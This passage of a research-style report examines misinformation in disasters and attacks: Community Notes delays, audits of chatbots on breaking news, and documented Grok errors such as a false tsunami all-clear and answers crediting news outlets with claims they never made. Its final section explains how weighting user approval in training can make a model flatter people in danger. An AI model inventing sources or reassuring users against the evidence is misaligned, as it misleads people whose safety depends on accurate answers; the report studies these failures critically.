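Community Notes, the volunteer corrections that X displays only when contributors with differing views rate them helpful, give users information instead of a reminder. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) tracked 40,078 posts from March to June 2023 that had a proposed note. X displayed a note on 6,757 of them. To estimate what would have happened to each of these without the note, the researchers combined similar posts whose proposed notes never appeared, weighting them to match the post's earlier growth.

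After a note appeared, a post gained 46.1 percent fewer reposts and 13.5 percent fewer views than expected. Over the post's whole life, the reductions were only 11.6 percent and 5.5 percent, because most people had seen it before the note appeared. The results also depended heavily on how quickly the note appeared.

| Time from post to note | Fall in reposts after the note | Fall in reposts over the post's life |
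|---|---|---|
| 1 to 12 hours | 49.6% | 24.9% |
| 12 to 23 hours | 44.1% | 12.3% |
| 23 to 47 hours | 38.8% | 4.3% |
| More than 47 hours | 6.2% | 0.1% |

Slaughter and colleagues warn that posts that get a note quickly may differ in other ways from those that get one late. The pattern still makes sense, since a note can't undo earlier reposts. Among posts whose notes took more than 47 hours to appear, views grew somewhat faster than expected, perhaps because the note drew attention to an old post.

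*Community-Based Fact-Checking Reduces the Spread of Misleading Posts on Social Media*, from the University of Giessen, estimated that notes reduce later spread by 61.2 percent and make authors more likely to delete their posts. It also found that notes often arrive after the most viral stage. This delay may explain why an analysis cited in *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) found no significant fall in engagement when X introduced notes across the platform. Notes can work well on the posts they reach but come too late to change the total much.

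### The delay in ordinary weeks and in a crisis

*Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) found that half of the posts that received a helpful note got it within 15.3 hours. The average was 65.7 hours because some notes arrived very late. Fortune (2025) reported an average of 14 days from a study by the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas. For emergencies, the 15.3-hour median is more useful than either average, but many emergencies are over sooner than that.

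*Better with Experience* (2026) found that posts about health waited a median of six to seven hours for someone to write a note, and that the note then waited a median of another six to seven hours for raters to reach a verdict. Only 10.1 percent of the health notes ever received a "helpful" rating.

Community Notes sometimes appear faster during a major news event. ProPublica and the Tow Center examined false posts about the Israel–Hamas war and found a median delay of just over five hours in early November 2023, after X had improved the system. But these medians cover only posts that got a note, and in the disasters and attacks that researchers have checked, most false posts did not get one.

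*The trust-consensus paradox* (de la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld, 2025) examined 50 false or harmful posts from after Hurricanes Helene and Milton in 2024, with a combined 111 million views. Five had a visible note, which typically took 46 hours to appear. In a similar sample from after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump, just over a fifth had one. The researchers chose posts with high engagement, so these rates may not apply to less popular falsehoods. They also saw an influencer ask more than 100,000 followers to vote against a note on the influencer's own post, which called Hurricane Milton manufactured. Within an hour, the note received a surge of unhelpful ratings and disappeared.

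Adding more writers can't solve this problem if the raters disagree. DiResta's *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* tracked, over several days, a false rumour that reached the US president's account. Contributors proposed 60 notes on the posts that spread it, 51 of them accurate, and X displayed none. Nearly all had plenty of ratings but no agreement between the two sides. Requiring that agreement protects the system from partisan abuse, but it also blocks notes when a rumour divides people by party, as many rumours about attackers do.

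### Notes drafted by AI

Since September 2025, X has let outside developers run AI programs that propose notes, while human contributors still decide which ones appear. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran such a program for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 that people had written on the same posts. Raters in the political centre scored the AI notes about ten percentage points higher, but X displayed 13 percent of the AI notes and 18 percent of the human ones.

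Timing probably explains much of that. X offered a post to AI writers only after enough users had flagged it, so when a post received notes from both a person and an AI, the person's note usually came first. Later notes get fewer ratings, and the scoring formula marks down notes with few ratings.

*AI Writers on Community Notes*, a report by the US think tank R Street, seems to show the reverse. Over seven months, X displayed 18.0 percent of AI notes and 8.9 percent of human notes. But the report compared all notes rather than notes on the same posts, and the AI programs worked from lists of posts that users already suspected. Raters took about as long to reach a verdict on AI notes (a median of 6.0 hours) as on human ones (6.3 hours), a result more relevant to emergencies.

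The programs have since become faster and now write far more notes. The team that runs Community Notes describes its own AI writer in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026). In June 2026 this program alone wrote 52 percent of the notes that X displayed. When it and someone else both proposed a note on a post, it was first 60 percent of the time. X now gives the best AI writers a much longer list of posts, which need less evidence of suspicion to be included. A tenth of these posts reach the list within nine minutes of publication, but the median post is already about three hours old when it arrives.

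Miller and colleagues don't report how long readers then wait for the note to appear. They observe that human writers often do best on fast-changing topics. This fits how the program works, since it doesn't write a note when it can't find good enough sources, and there may be none in the first hour of a disaster.

Faster drafting also produces more unapproved text. Columbia Journalism Review described a proposed note that wrongly dated an MSNBC video of a protest to 2017. X never approved the note, but screenshots of it spread, and Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim in a tweet that was later deleted. A draft note wrongly saying that a flood video is old could spread the same way during the flood.

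### Using these results in an emergency

The simulations depend partly on the results of the trials. Bak-Coleman and colleagues based their assumption about prompts on earlier experiments, which suggested that a reminder improves people's judgment by 10 to 20 percent. In their model, this effect multiplies because each person who doesn't share a story also prevents later shares. If the true effect is as small as the replication suggests, or fades with repeated use, the simulated benefit shrinks too.

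If a circuit breaker slowed a post after two hours and the post got its note at the median time of about 15 hours, the platform would have to hold the post back for 13 hours. That delay might be acceptable for a claim about who carried out an attack, but it would be as bad as deletion for a warning that a dam is failing. A breaker therefore needs either a much faster check, with staff who can call the local authorities, or an exemption for warnings that the platform can recognize.

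Companies could measure this trade-off without experimenting on people in danger. They hold minute-by-minute records from past fires, floods and attacks. They could test a proposed threshold or circuit breaker on those records and count how many false posts it would have slowed, along with how many evacuation notices and calls for rescue. The replay couldn't show how users would have reacted to a different feed, but it would show whether a rule delays the fire department's posts before anyone relies on that rule.

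## AI assistants during disasters and attacks

Circuit breakers and Community Notes act on public posts, but most answers from AI assistants are private. Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, is a partial exception. Since March 2025, X users have been able to tag it under a post to ask whether the post is true, and it replies in public. Most of the documented errors are therefore Grok's, though Grok may not make the most errors.

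The table shows how several kinds of failure can produce a wrong answer when a resident in the invented wildfire asks at 12:30 whether the main road is open.

| Failure | What the assistant might answer |
|---|---|
| Retrieval of false material | Arsonists have blocked the road (a rumour from a feed) |
| Stale fact | The road is open (true at noon, but not since 12:20) |
| Misread image | The resident's photo of the burning road shows a different fire |
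| Wrong time | The county reopened the road at 12:15 (it did not) |
| Invented support | The fire department has confirmed that the road is open (it has not) |

One answer can combine several of these. Outsiders usually have to infer the cause from the wording, because they can't see which documents the assistant found.

### The tsunami warning of 29 July 2025

Grok's false claim that Hawaii's tsunami warning had been cancelled can be checked against official records. The Pacific Tsunami Warning Center (2025) published its messages with their times, and its director, McCreery, gives a more exact timeline in *PTWC Response as a US TWC*. All times below are Hawaii time.

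| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:25 pm | The earthquake occurs |
| 1:33 pm | The centre issues a tsunami watch |
| 2:03 pm | A deep-ocean sensor measures a wave of 0.9 metres |
| 2:43 pm | The centre issues a warning and expects the first wave at 7:17 pm |
| 3:23 pm | The centre cancels the warning, according to Grok; it issued no message at this time |
| 3:51 pm | The centre's next message keeps the warning in force |
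| 7:10 pm | The tsunami begins to reach Hawaii |
| 10:38 pm | The centre downgrades the warning to an advisory |
| 8:58 am, 30 July | The centre cancels the advisory |

Grok wrote that the centre had cancelled the warning "after data showed no significant waves" and that Hawaii was safe. Four minutes later it correctly told another user that evacuations were continuing and warnings were active. Both answers appear in an SFGate article that The Star republished as *US tech companies skewered over false tsunami information*. The article doesn't make clear whether Grok also posted the false answer at about 3:23 pm. If it did, anyone who believed the answer had almost four hours to return to the shore before the waves arrived.

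A stale fact can't explain the cancellation time Grok gave, because the centre had not cancelled any warning for this tsunami. A data void is also unlikely, since Grok gave the correct answer within minutes. Grok may have found a false post or a report about an earlier tsunami, but nobody has traced the source, and there is no evidence that a popular post was involved. The highest wave measured by a Hawaiian gauge was 1.74 metres above normal sea level, and the islands escaped major damage. SFGate reported that users were angry, but did not report that anyone had gone back to the coast because of Grok.

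Users also complained about Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that often appear above its search results. One critic called an overview about the tsunami "dangerously wrong", but had added "+ai" to the search to make it appear, so the complaint is good evidence of what Google's system could produce but not of what an ordinary search would have displayed. Google replied that Search updates quickly and "now" had a dedicated alert, which doesn't establish what people saw earlier. X did not respond to SFGate. Grok replied to one complaint with "We'll improve accuracy", but the chatbot generated that reply too, so it isn't a commitment from the company.

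### One fake airport and 312 answers

Six weeks before the tsunami, X users asked Grok about footage from the war between Israel and Iran. *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025), a study by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), covers the first days of the fighting. The researchers used a monitoring tool to collect about 450,000 of Grok's posts in English, Arabic and Spanish from 12 to 15 June. They then used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to identify nearly 130,000 posts about the conflict, almost half of which dealt with misinformation or verification.

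The study doesn't give an error rate for all these posts. Its best evidence concerns one AI-generated video of a destroyed airport, supposedly in Tel Aviv, which had more than 6.8 million views. Users tagged Grok under the video 353 times and received 312 answers. Before a Community Note appeared, 31 percent of the answers confirmed damage at Tel Aviv's airport, and another 3 percent confirmed damage but named a different airport. If the answers were independent, two people who asked separately had about a 45 percent chance of getting conflicting answers on whether the damage was real (2 × 0.34 × 0.66).

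In some of these answers, Grok claimed that text in the video read "Gaza" or "Beirut Airport", although the only text was "Tel Aviv" in Arabic. Other answers blamed a real missile attack on the airport on 4 May, more than a month earlier. For a second fake video, of collapsing buildings, Grok relied on accurate reports from CBS News, Newsweek and CNN. Those reports made the video plausible because they established that there was a war, but they were not evidence that the video was real.

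The earliest screenshot of the Community Note dates from 2:39 pm, and Grok began citing the note at 2:40. It used the note 67 times to reject the airport video, though a few later answers still treated the footage as real. Grok was therefore more accurate after volunteers had checked the video, but in many emergencies such a check will come too late.

Better sources don't always prevent the error. During the same war, people claimed that flight-tracking data showed a Chinese cargo plane secretly flying to Iran. The flight-tracking service told Talbot and Olson, who work for the ratings company NewsGuard, that no such plane had entered Iranian airspace. Six days after the claim first appeared, six of 11 assistants repeated it as fact (Talbot and Olson, 2025, in *AI False Claims Monitor*). The Telegraph and News.com.au had published the claim, so an assistant restricted to established newspapers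 could still have found it.

### The killing of Charlie Kirk

On 10 September 2025 a gunman killed Charlie Kirk, a conservative activist, at Utah Valley University. CBS News found a dozen Grok answers from the next day that described Kirk as alive. The X account of Perplexity, an AI search engine, posted the same claim, according to NewsGuard's *After Kirk Assassination, AI 'Fact Checks' Spread False Claims* (2025).

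These errors look like the result of stale facts, since a model trained before the shooting would treat Kirk as alive unless a search corrected it. But in one answer, Grok had the correct information and didn't use it properly. It mentioned that news outlets and President Trump had confirmed Kirk's death, and still described it as a "meme" (Engadget's *Grok claimed the Charlie Kirk assassination video was a 'meme edit'*). Grok also misread the video of the shooting as a comic edit.

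Before police named the suspect in the Charlie Kirk shooting, Grok identified the wrong person in at least ten posts that CBS News found. In one answer, it accused a 77-year-old retired banker, citing "verified reports from CNN, NYT, and Fox News", though none of those outlets had named him as the suspect. He had been in Toronto at the time. The rumour seems to have started with an X account posing as a Nevada television station, according to Daily Hive's *Retired Canadian falsely identified as Charlie Kirk shooter*.

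Grok repeated a false rumour about the Toronto man and wrongly credited three large news organizations with naming him. This made its answer harder to doubt than the search results after the 2017 Las Vegas shooting, when people who searched for the wrongly accused man could see that the links led to 4chan.

Grok also produced "enhanced" versions of the FBI's photographs during the manhunt. A sheriff's office in Utah reposted one, then added a warning that it appeared to be AI-enhanced and had distorted the clothing and face. When someone searched for the last person to ask Kirk a question, Google's AI Overview wrongly identified that man as the person the FBI wanted. The error no longer appeared by the next morning.

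Google told CBS News that its systems might have misinterpreted web pages or missed context. It told NewsGuard that a different overview, which falsely placed Kirk on a Ukrainian list of enemies, violated its policies. Perplexity removed its bot from X, saying the bot lacked improvements the company had made to its technology. X did not respond to CBS News or NewsGuard.

### Bondi Beach

Attackers killed 15 people at a Jewish festival at Bondi Beach, Sydney, on 14 December 2025. At about 6:45 pm a bystander, Ahmed al-Ahmed, took a gun from one of the attackers. A website registered that day, with a name like that of a real Australian news outlet, instead credited an invented IT worker called "Edward Crabtree".

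The false story naming Crabtree was on X by 9:46 pm. By about 11 pm, a television network had correctly named al-Ahmed and experts had identified the site carrying the story as fake, according to Indicator's *How the Crabtree conspiracy played out on X's Community Notes*. Startup Daily's *How AI played a central role in spreading misinformation* (2025) reports that Grok first repeated the hoax at 12:25 am. Over the next few hours, Grok named Crabtree, then offered both names, then called the Crabtree story fake. At 4 am it was still sometimes naming Crabtree.

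Correct information had been available for more than an hour before Grok's first known error. But some users had put the false name in their questions, asking Grok who Edward Crabtree was. A search for an invented name will mostly find pages that repeat the invention, so these questions may have created a data void. Like the hoax article, Grok's answer said that the hero had pinned the gunman down until police arrived, which strongly suggests that Grok had retrieved the article or posts copied from it.

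Grok misread images of the attack as well. It described the video of al-Ahmed as showing a man climbing a palm tree, and misidentified him in a photograph as an Israeli hostage. It attributed another scene to a cyclone, then corrected itself after a user pressed it, according to AFP's *Grok spews misinformation about deadly Australia shooting* (2025). When people accused an injured survivor of being a "crisis actor", some shared an answer in which Grok called a real photograph of him staged. After Parkland, conspiracy theorists had to take an old news clip out of context to make that accusation, whereas after Bondi Grok gave them a supposed fact-check.

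AAP FactCheck's *Misinformation exploits confusion, grief after Bondi attack* reports that X users attached a Community Note to Grok's palm-tree answer. Grok's answers gradually improved after users corrected it, according to Information Age's *Grok lies about Bondi Beach shooting*, but news coverage was growing at the same time and may have caused the improvement. xAI replied "Legacy Media Lies" to both AFP and Information Age.

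### More systematic checks in 2026

Assistants were still misidentifying war footage in 2026. During the new war with Iran, Grok identified an old video of a strike in Gaza as recent footage from Tehran (Factnameh, in *Grok Amplifies Misinformation*). In February, Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, began asking Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT about claims just before publishing its own articles on those claims. It found several errors, including assistants wrongly saying that footage came from Iran or Israel.

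NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), published in August, reported a better result. Journalists asked assistants about false stories from current events, for example why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, and the assistants did "surprisingly well". NPR graded the answers with fact-checks NewsGuard had already written, so reliable material may have been easy to find by then. Full Fact asked its questions before its own correction existed, which is closer to the situation in an emergency. The two tests also used different questions, and an assistant can be good at rejecting a false written claim but bad at recognizing a street in a video.

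### Answers that helped

Grok's second answer about the tsunami gave someone the correct and useful information that evacuations were under way. Grok also sometimes made rumours harder to defend. The man who posted the fake airport video challenged others to check it with Grok, then asked Grok himself, and the reply contradicted him.

DFRLab gives another encouraging example. A post with over four million views claimed that an Iranian general was an Israeli agent and was safe in Israel. In more than 170 answers, Grok consistently said that it could not verify the claim. This is often the best possible answer in the first hours of an emergency, and an assistant can give it without any special source.

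None of these examples shows that an assistant led someone to safety. Such cases may exist but go unreported, because a person who gets a good answer about an evacuation route has little reason to publish it. *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?* (Bittle, 2026) suggests that chatbots could help with disaster communication if people take them seriously. AFP reports that researchers find AI models useful to professional fact-checkers for working out where a picture was taken. In that job, a trained person checks the answer before anyone acts on it.

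### The part engagement played

Engagement clearly influenced which falsehoods people brought to Grok. The airport video already had a huge audience, and hundreds of users asked about it because they had come across it. Grok's replies then became posts that people could share. After Bondi, users asked Grok about Crabtree under viral posts praising al-Ahmed, and used its replies to contradict those posts. The Startup Daily article expressed doubt that the replies spread far, and suggested that people were mostly using Grok to reinforce what they already believed.

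It is only conjecture that assistants choose false material because it is popular. Talbot and Olson state that the models' answers typically reflect what is most widespread online, but their audit didn't vary how widespread a claim was. DFRLab found that Grok's posts closely matched the dominant stories on X, but that would happen even if Grok ignored popularity, because users were asking about those stories. The Crabtree hoax came from a new site with only one other article, so matching an unusual name seems a better explanation than popularity. X could test the idea by comparing the posts Grok retrieved to less popular posts on the same subject.

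### Screenshots and missing totals

A screenshot of a bad answer may leave out the earlier conversation, the exact time or a setting the user changed, like the "+ai" in the Google search. The original can also disappear. Perplexity's bot deleted one of its posts about Kirk, and the post that prompted Grok's first known answer about Crabtree is gone.

Like other incident records, screenshots over-represent failures. CBS News counted ten false identifications by Grok, but not the answers in which it identified the suspect correctly or declined to guess. An NPR story published by Michigan Public (2025) noted that companies had not shared data on how often people ask assistants about current events. Without that data, nobody outside the companies can calculate how many people received false answers.

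A few correct answers are also inconclusive. Before the note appeared under the airport video, about a third of Grok's answers said the damage was real. Someone who asked three times would have had about a 29 percent chance of never getting such an answer, again assuming independent answers. A person who got that result could reasonably have concluded that Grok had identified the video as fake.

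## Audits of AI assistants on same-day news

An audit counts an assistant's correct answers as well as its mistakes, unlike a collection of screenshots. But audits in 2025 and 2026 produced very different results. In one, the best assistant got about one question in 22 wrong. In others, assistants repeated false claims in more than a quarter of their answers.

### Two weeks of BBC news

Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested six assistants from 9 to 22 February 2026. Each day they collected the top 15 articles from each of six BBC services (English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish). An AI model turned each service's daily articles into 25 five-option multiple-choice questions. Over 14 days this produced 2,100 questions and 12,600 answers. Most questions were about a detail from an article, such as a number, a name,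 a place or a quotation. The assistants could search the web, and generally had to, because their training had ended before the events.

| Assistant | Correct, all six languages | Correct, Hindi | Correct, English questions with a false premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | 90.0% | Not tested |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 86.0% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 88.0% | 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 82.0% | 46% |
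| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 75.4% | 19% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | 54.6% | Not tested |

The overall scores are a large improvement over those on an earlier test that used weekly news quizzes, where the best systems scored about 60 percent in 2022 and just over 80 percent in 2024. Newer models have come out since February 2026, so the table doesn't describe the models people use now.

If one million people each asked one question, 44,000 would get a wrong answer at Gemini 3 Flash's error rate of 4.4 percent, and 150,000 would at GPT-5's rate of 15 percent. On an ordinary day most of these errors would do little harm, since the audit included questions about topics such as the budget of a television series.

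In an emergency, many of the million people might ask the same question, such as whether an evacuation order still applies. An average over 2,100 different questions can't predict how many of them would get a wrong answer, which could be almost nobody or almost everyone. In June 2025, for example, about a third of an earlier Grok version's answers about one fake airport video were wrong.

People also don't normally give an assistant five options to choose from. On 6 April, Suzgun and colleagues asked one day's questions with and without the options. Without them, accuracy fell from 86.9 percent to about 71 percent. The best systems lost 11 to 13 percentage points and GPT-4o mini lost 22. If the same loss applied to the February results, Gemini 3 Flash would be wrong about one time in six. But the graders marked answers such as "I could not find" as incorrect, so some of the loss may come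 from assistants giving no answer rather than a false one.

### Finding the right source

Suzgun and colleagues used three AI models to sort the 1,497 wrong answers by cause. In 38.8 percent, the assistant had found nothing useful. In another 32.7 percent, it had found a source on the same subject with different details and answered from that. Failed retrieval accounted for over 70 percent of the errors, while misreading the right source accounted for only 3.3 percent. These figures are approximate because all three models agreed on only about half of the errors. When the researchers switched off web search in a separate test, accuracy on the English questions fell by 31 to 46 points.

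Some questions concerned a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, that February. One asked when a town councillor had learned that his wife was safe. The BBC had reported that it was after 17:00. Gemini 3 Pro found that the shooting began at 13:20 and the lockdown lasted more than two hours, and inferred that he had heard at about 15:30. That mistake would hurt nobody, but an assistant that reasoned the same way about an evacuation order could give people a time to go home that no official had announced.

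Retrieval failed most often on local details, such as incidents in villages and decisions by local administrators. Much of the information people need in an emergency is equally local. A county may announce a road closure only on its own website, which search engines probably index less thoroughly than the BBC's. The audit therefore likely overstates how well the same assistants would have answered questions about a wildfire near a small town.

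Every assistant did worst in Hindi, with average accuracy of 79 percent compared with 89 to 91 percent in the other languages. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) puts the error rate without GPT-4o mini at about 16 percent in Hindi and 5 to 8 percent elsewhere. The assistants understood Hindi well, but their searches often led them to English sources. For example, one question was about the share of the world's merchant sailors who are Indian. The BBC's Hindi article gave the figure as 7 percent, but one assistant found an English page that gave 10 to 12 percent and answered 10.

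Part of this gap comes from the mix of stories, because BBC Hindi covers more local news. The researchers also sent every question from servers in the United States, which may have made English results more likely. Someone in India might get better answers, though the audit didn't test this.

### Questions that contain a mistake

After the Bondi Beach attack, some users asked Grok about the invented hero by name. Suzgun and colleagues tested this kind of question more systematically. They changed one fact in each of 100 English questions, added the option "Insufficient information to answer", and gave the questions to four assistants. In one question, they stated that all nine people missing after an avalanche near Lake Tahoe were dead, then asked who the six survivors were. One wrong option was the article's description of the nine victims.

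When questions contained a false premise, assistants that had answered 88 to 96 percent of normal questions correctly got only 19 to 70 percent right. GPT-5 scored 19 percent, barely above the roughly 17 percent expected from guessing. It noticed the false premise in 36 percent of the questions, compared with 80 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Assistants often noticed the false premise but still answered incorrectly. Claude 4.5 Sonnet noticed it in 78 percent of the questions but chose the right option in only 46 percent.

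For someone in danger, an answer that points out a mistake in the question but gets a detail wrong is much better than one that accepts the mistake. If a resident asks which shelter replaced the one that burned down, and no shelter has burned down, an assistant helps most by saying so. The researchers wrote their false premises to be subtle and used only four days of news, so the percentages don't show how often ordinary mistakes lead to wrong answers.

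### Claims awaiting a fact-check

Full Fact's 2026 trial used harder material, false claims that were already circulating. Its reporters put neutral questions to three Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT, and asked them again after publishing their corrections. In five months they listed 39 major errors. These are list entries rather than individual wrong answers, since some cover as many as four models and five record an earlier error that persisted after Full Fact published its correction. Full Fact doesn't give the total number of questions, so an error rate can't be calculated.

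Most of the errors involved pictures or video, including several from the war with Iran. Grok and ChatGPT misidentified footage of a fire in Glasgow as Tel Aviv, and ChatGPT added a date, a street and the Israeli outlet that had supposedly published it first. Grok, ChatGPT and one Gemini model treated a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant as real. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the opposite mistake, labelling real footage of a market fire as AI-generated. In an emergency, that kind of error could lead people to ignore real video of an approaching fire.

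Some answers improved after Full Fact published its corrections. All the models that had treated a fake photograph of a broken aeroplane window as real changed their answers. Grok also stopped describing an AI-generated image of burning ambulances as real, and cited Full Fact's article. But it still described the human chain as real, and two Gemini models continued to treat a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II Moon mission as real.

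OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used developer access rather than ordinary ChatGPT, and had given the models links to social media posts instead of the images. The second point could matter a great deal, because a model that can't open a link has to guess what it shows, though it could still respond that it can't see the image.

Google also objected to the use of developer access and said the Gemini models were out of date. It retested the claims on the Gemini website and reported that they were "consistently debunked". Google ran this test after Full Fact had contacted it, so it doesn't show what the website would have answered earlier. Two of the three models belonged to an older generation, but the third, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was from the newest generation at the time and made several of the errors. Suzgun and colleagues also used developer access, so their results may also differ from what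 people see in the apps.

### Why the scores vary so much

NewsGuard's regular audits also test false claims, but only some of their questions are neutral. For the June 2025 audit, Talbot and Olson asked 11 assistants about ten false claims in three ways: as a neutral user, as someone who assumes the claim is true, and as someone who wants help spreading it. The assistants repeated the falsehood in 28 percent of the answers, gave no real answer in 12 percent and debunked it in 60 percent. Talbot and Olson counted an answer that repeated the claim as misinformation even if it also urged caution.

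A month later, according to NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025), the assistants repeated only 20 percent of the falsehoods and debunked 75 percent. The assistants are unlikely to have improved that much in a month, and the claims tested had changed. Talbot and Olson blamed the June result on breaking news, when reliable information was often scarce or late. That explanation is plausible and worrying for emergencies. But each claim makes up a tenth of the answers, so replacing one claim could change the result by up to ten points.

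NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compares AI assistants' responses in August 2024 and August 2025. The share that repeated falsehoods rose from 18 to 35 percent, while the share that gave no real answer fell from 31 percent to zero. The share that debunked the falsehoods must therefore have risen from 51 to 65 percent. Among the questions the assistants answered, the false share rose from 26 to 35 percent, so they became more helpful overall but less reliable when they answered. NewsGuard attributes the change to web search, which led assistants to answer more often but exposed them to unreliable sites. In January 2026 they still repeated falsehoods more than 28 percent of the time, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026).

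A 2026 test by NPR and NewsGuard had a more favourable result. Six assistants answered 30 questions about 15 false stories that Russia, China or Iran had promoted. Half the questions were neutral and half assumed the story was true. None came from someone trying to produce propaganda. The assistants debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time.

NPR also found that assistants failed less often than ordinary search engines. For this comparison, a page of search results failed only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood uncritically, and an assistant failed only if it didn't challenge the falsehood at all. Both standards are lenient, because search users still have to choose a good link and assistant users have to read as far as the warning. In one answer, Meta AI didn't cast doubt on a false story until the sixth paragraph.

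The AI summaries above search results did worse than both. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, but Microsoft Bing's usually didn't. This matters in an emergency because people who type a question into a search engine may read the summary without opening a link. Google disagreed with NPR's method, saying many of the "failed" answers contained useful context and links and that such questions were rare.

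The mix of questions can greatly affect an assistant's score. Suppose an assistant gives good answers to 95 percent of neutral questions, 60 percent of questions that assume a falsehood and 30 percent of requests for propaganda. It would score 62 percent with NewsGuard's mix, 78 percent with NPR's and 95 percent on neutral questions alone. NewsGuard defends its mix in *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*, arguing that real users include people with agendas and people who want to spread falsehoods. That is a good reason to test for misuse, but a frightened resident is unlikely to ask for propaganda. Neutral questions and questions that assume a falsehood are more relevant to emergencies, and an audit should report them separately.

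An audit's results depend as much on the subject of its questions as on their wording. In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that assistants repeated false claims from the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, in 33 percent of their answers. For *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues asked four assistants 13 questions about such claims that April. Only 5 percent of the 416 answers supported the falsehood. The researchers criticized NewsGuard for using obscure questions and for counting some answers as repeating a claim when they had identified it as disinformation.

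In Alyukov and colleagues' test, 34 answers cited the Pravda network's sites, all in response to narrow questions that established news outlets had covered little. None came from the three questions about widely debunked claims. The researchers concluded that data voids explained the citations better than a deliberate effort to manipulate the assistants. Questions early in an emergency are also narrow and poorly covered, so the low average of 5 percent is not very reassuring.

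The delay between NewsGuard's test and this one may also explain some of the difference. NewsGuard warns that repeating an audit weeks later will probably give different results, partly because assistants start citing new debunks. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) found that assistants relied heavily on fact-checking sites, which may not have published anything yet in the first hour of an emergency.

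### How to audit an emergency

None of these audits measures how assistants perform while an emergency is unfolding, because each relies on facts already established. Suzgun and colleagues asked about details that the BBC had published, and NewsGuard, NPR and Full Fact asked about claims that fact-checkers had already investigated. Outdated or confused times caused only 1.8 percent of the errors in the BBC audit, but each of its questions had one fixed answer, whereas the correct answer to a question about a moving fire can change as the fire moves.

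The audits' scoring doesn't suit emergencies either. NewsGuard counts an admission of uncertainty, such as "I do not have enough context to make a judgment", as a failure. The BBC audit counts a wrong figure for a television budget as much as a wrong casualty figure, and none of the audits has a separate category for telling people in danger that they are safe.

Auditors who wanted to measure how AI assistants answer questions during an emergency would have to prepare before it began. They could write questions with blanks for the place, such as "Is the road from __ to __ open?" and "Can I go home to __ now?", in the languages people speak there. Some questions should contain a likely mistake, and some should include a photograph. To avoid studying only famous failures, the auditors would start the test whenever certain agencies issued an evacuation order or a tsunami warning. Every ten minutes,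 they would ask each question several times through the ordinary apps and save the answers with their sources.

The answer key would have to change whenever the official messages did. The table applies this to the July 2025 tsunami warning for Hawaii. Grok gave the third answer, though it is uncertain when, and the other answers are invented.

| Hawaii time | Answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1:40 pm | A tsunami watch is in effect | Correct |
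| 2:50 pm | A tsunami watch is in effect | Outdated, because a warning replaced it at 2:43 pm |
| 3:23 pm | The centre has cancelled the warning | False all-clear |
| 10:45 pm | The warning is still in force | Outdated, but cautious |

Officials can be late or wrong, so the auditors would later score the answers again, this time against what actually happened. The first score would show whether an assistant used the information available at the time, and the second would show whether its answer would have kept people safe. The auditors would also put the same questions to a search engine to see whether people would have been better off without the assistant.

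An audit of AI assistants on same-day news would need to cover many emergencies, because even a thousand answers about one fire show only how an assistant handled that fire. If an assistant gave no false all-clear in 100 separate emergencies, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 percent (the upper limit of a 95 percent confidence interval). Collecting that many emergencies could take months, and companies might replace their models in the meantime. Auditors who saw a false all-clear would also have to report it to the company immediately, even though a correction would affect the rest of the test.

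The auditors would still be guessing what people ask in an emergency. Alyukov and colleagues want AI companies to publish aggregated data on how people use their assistants. For emergencies, a company could release a sample of the questions its assistant received during a past flood or fire, with personal details removed, and auditors could base their test questions on that sample.

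## AI assistants trained on user approval

An assistant can find the right page and still give a bad answer because it agrees too readily with the person asking. A resident who has decided to stay home during a wildfire will probably prefer an assistant that calls this sensible over one that urges them to leave. If a company trains its next model partly on such preferences, the model may learn to reassure people. Among AI assistants, this kind of training is the closest parallel to engagement ranking, because both use people's reactions as a proxy for what helps them.

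### How ratings reach the model

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updates ChatGPT. It starts with a model that has already learned from a large body of text and fine-tunes it on examples of ideal responses. Then comes reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to prompts, the company scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. OpenAI gives each signal a weight, much as X weights replies and likes:

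reward = (weight of accuracy × accuracy) + (weight of approval × approval) + …

OpenAI's account doesn't give the real weights. Suppose the resident in the invented wildfire asks whether to stay, accuracy has a weight of 1, and there are two possible answers.

| Answer (invented) | Accuracy | Approval | Reward, approval weight 0.5 | Reward, approval weight 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staying is reasonable | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 1.65 |
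| Leave now | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.10 | 1.50 |

Training favours the warning at the lower weight but the reassurance at the higher one, even though nobody has told the model to flatter anyone. People also tend to rate an answer when they read it, before they know whether it was right. A resident might click thumbs-up at noon, learn at four o'clock that the advice was terrible, and be too busy with the emergency to correct the rating.

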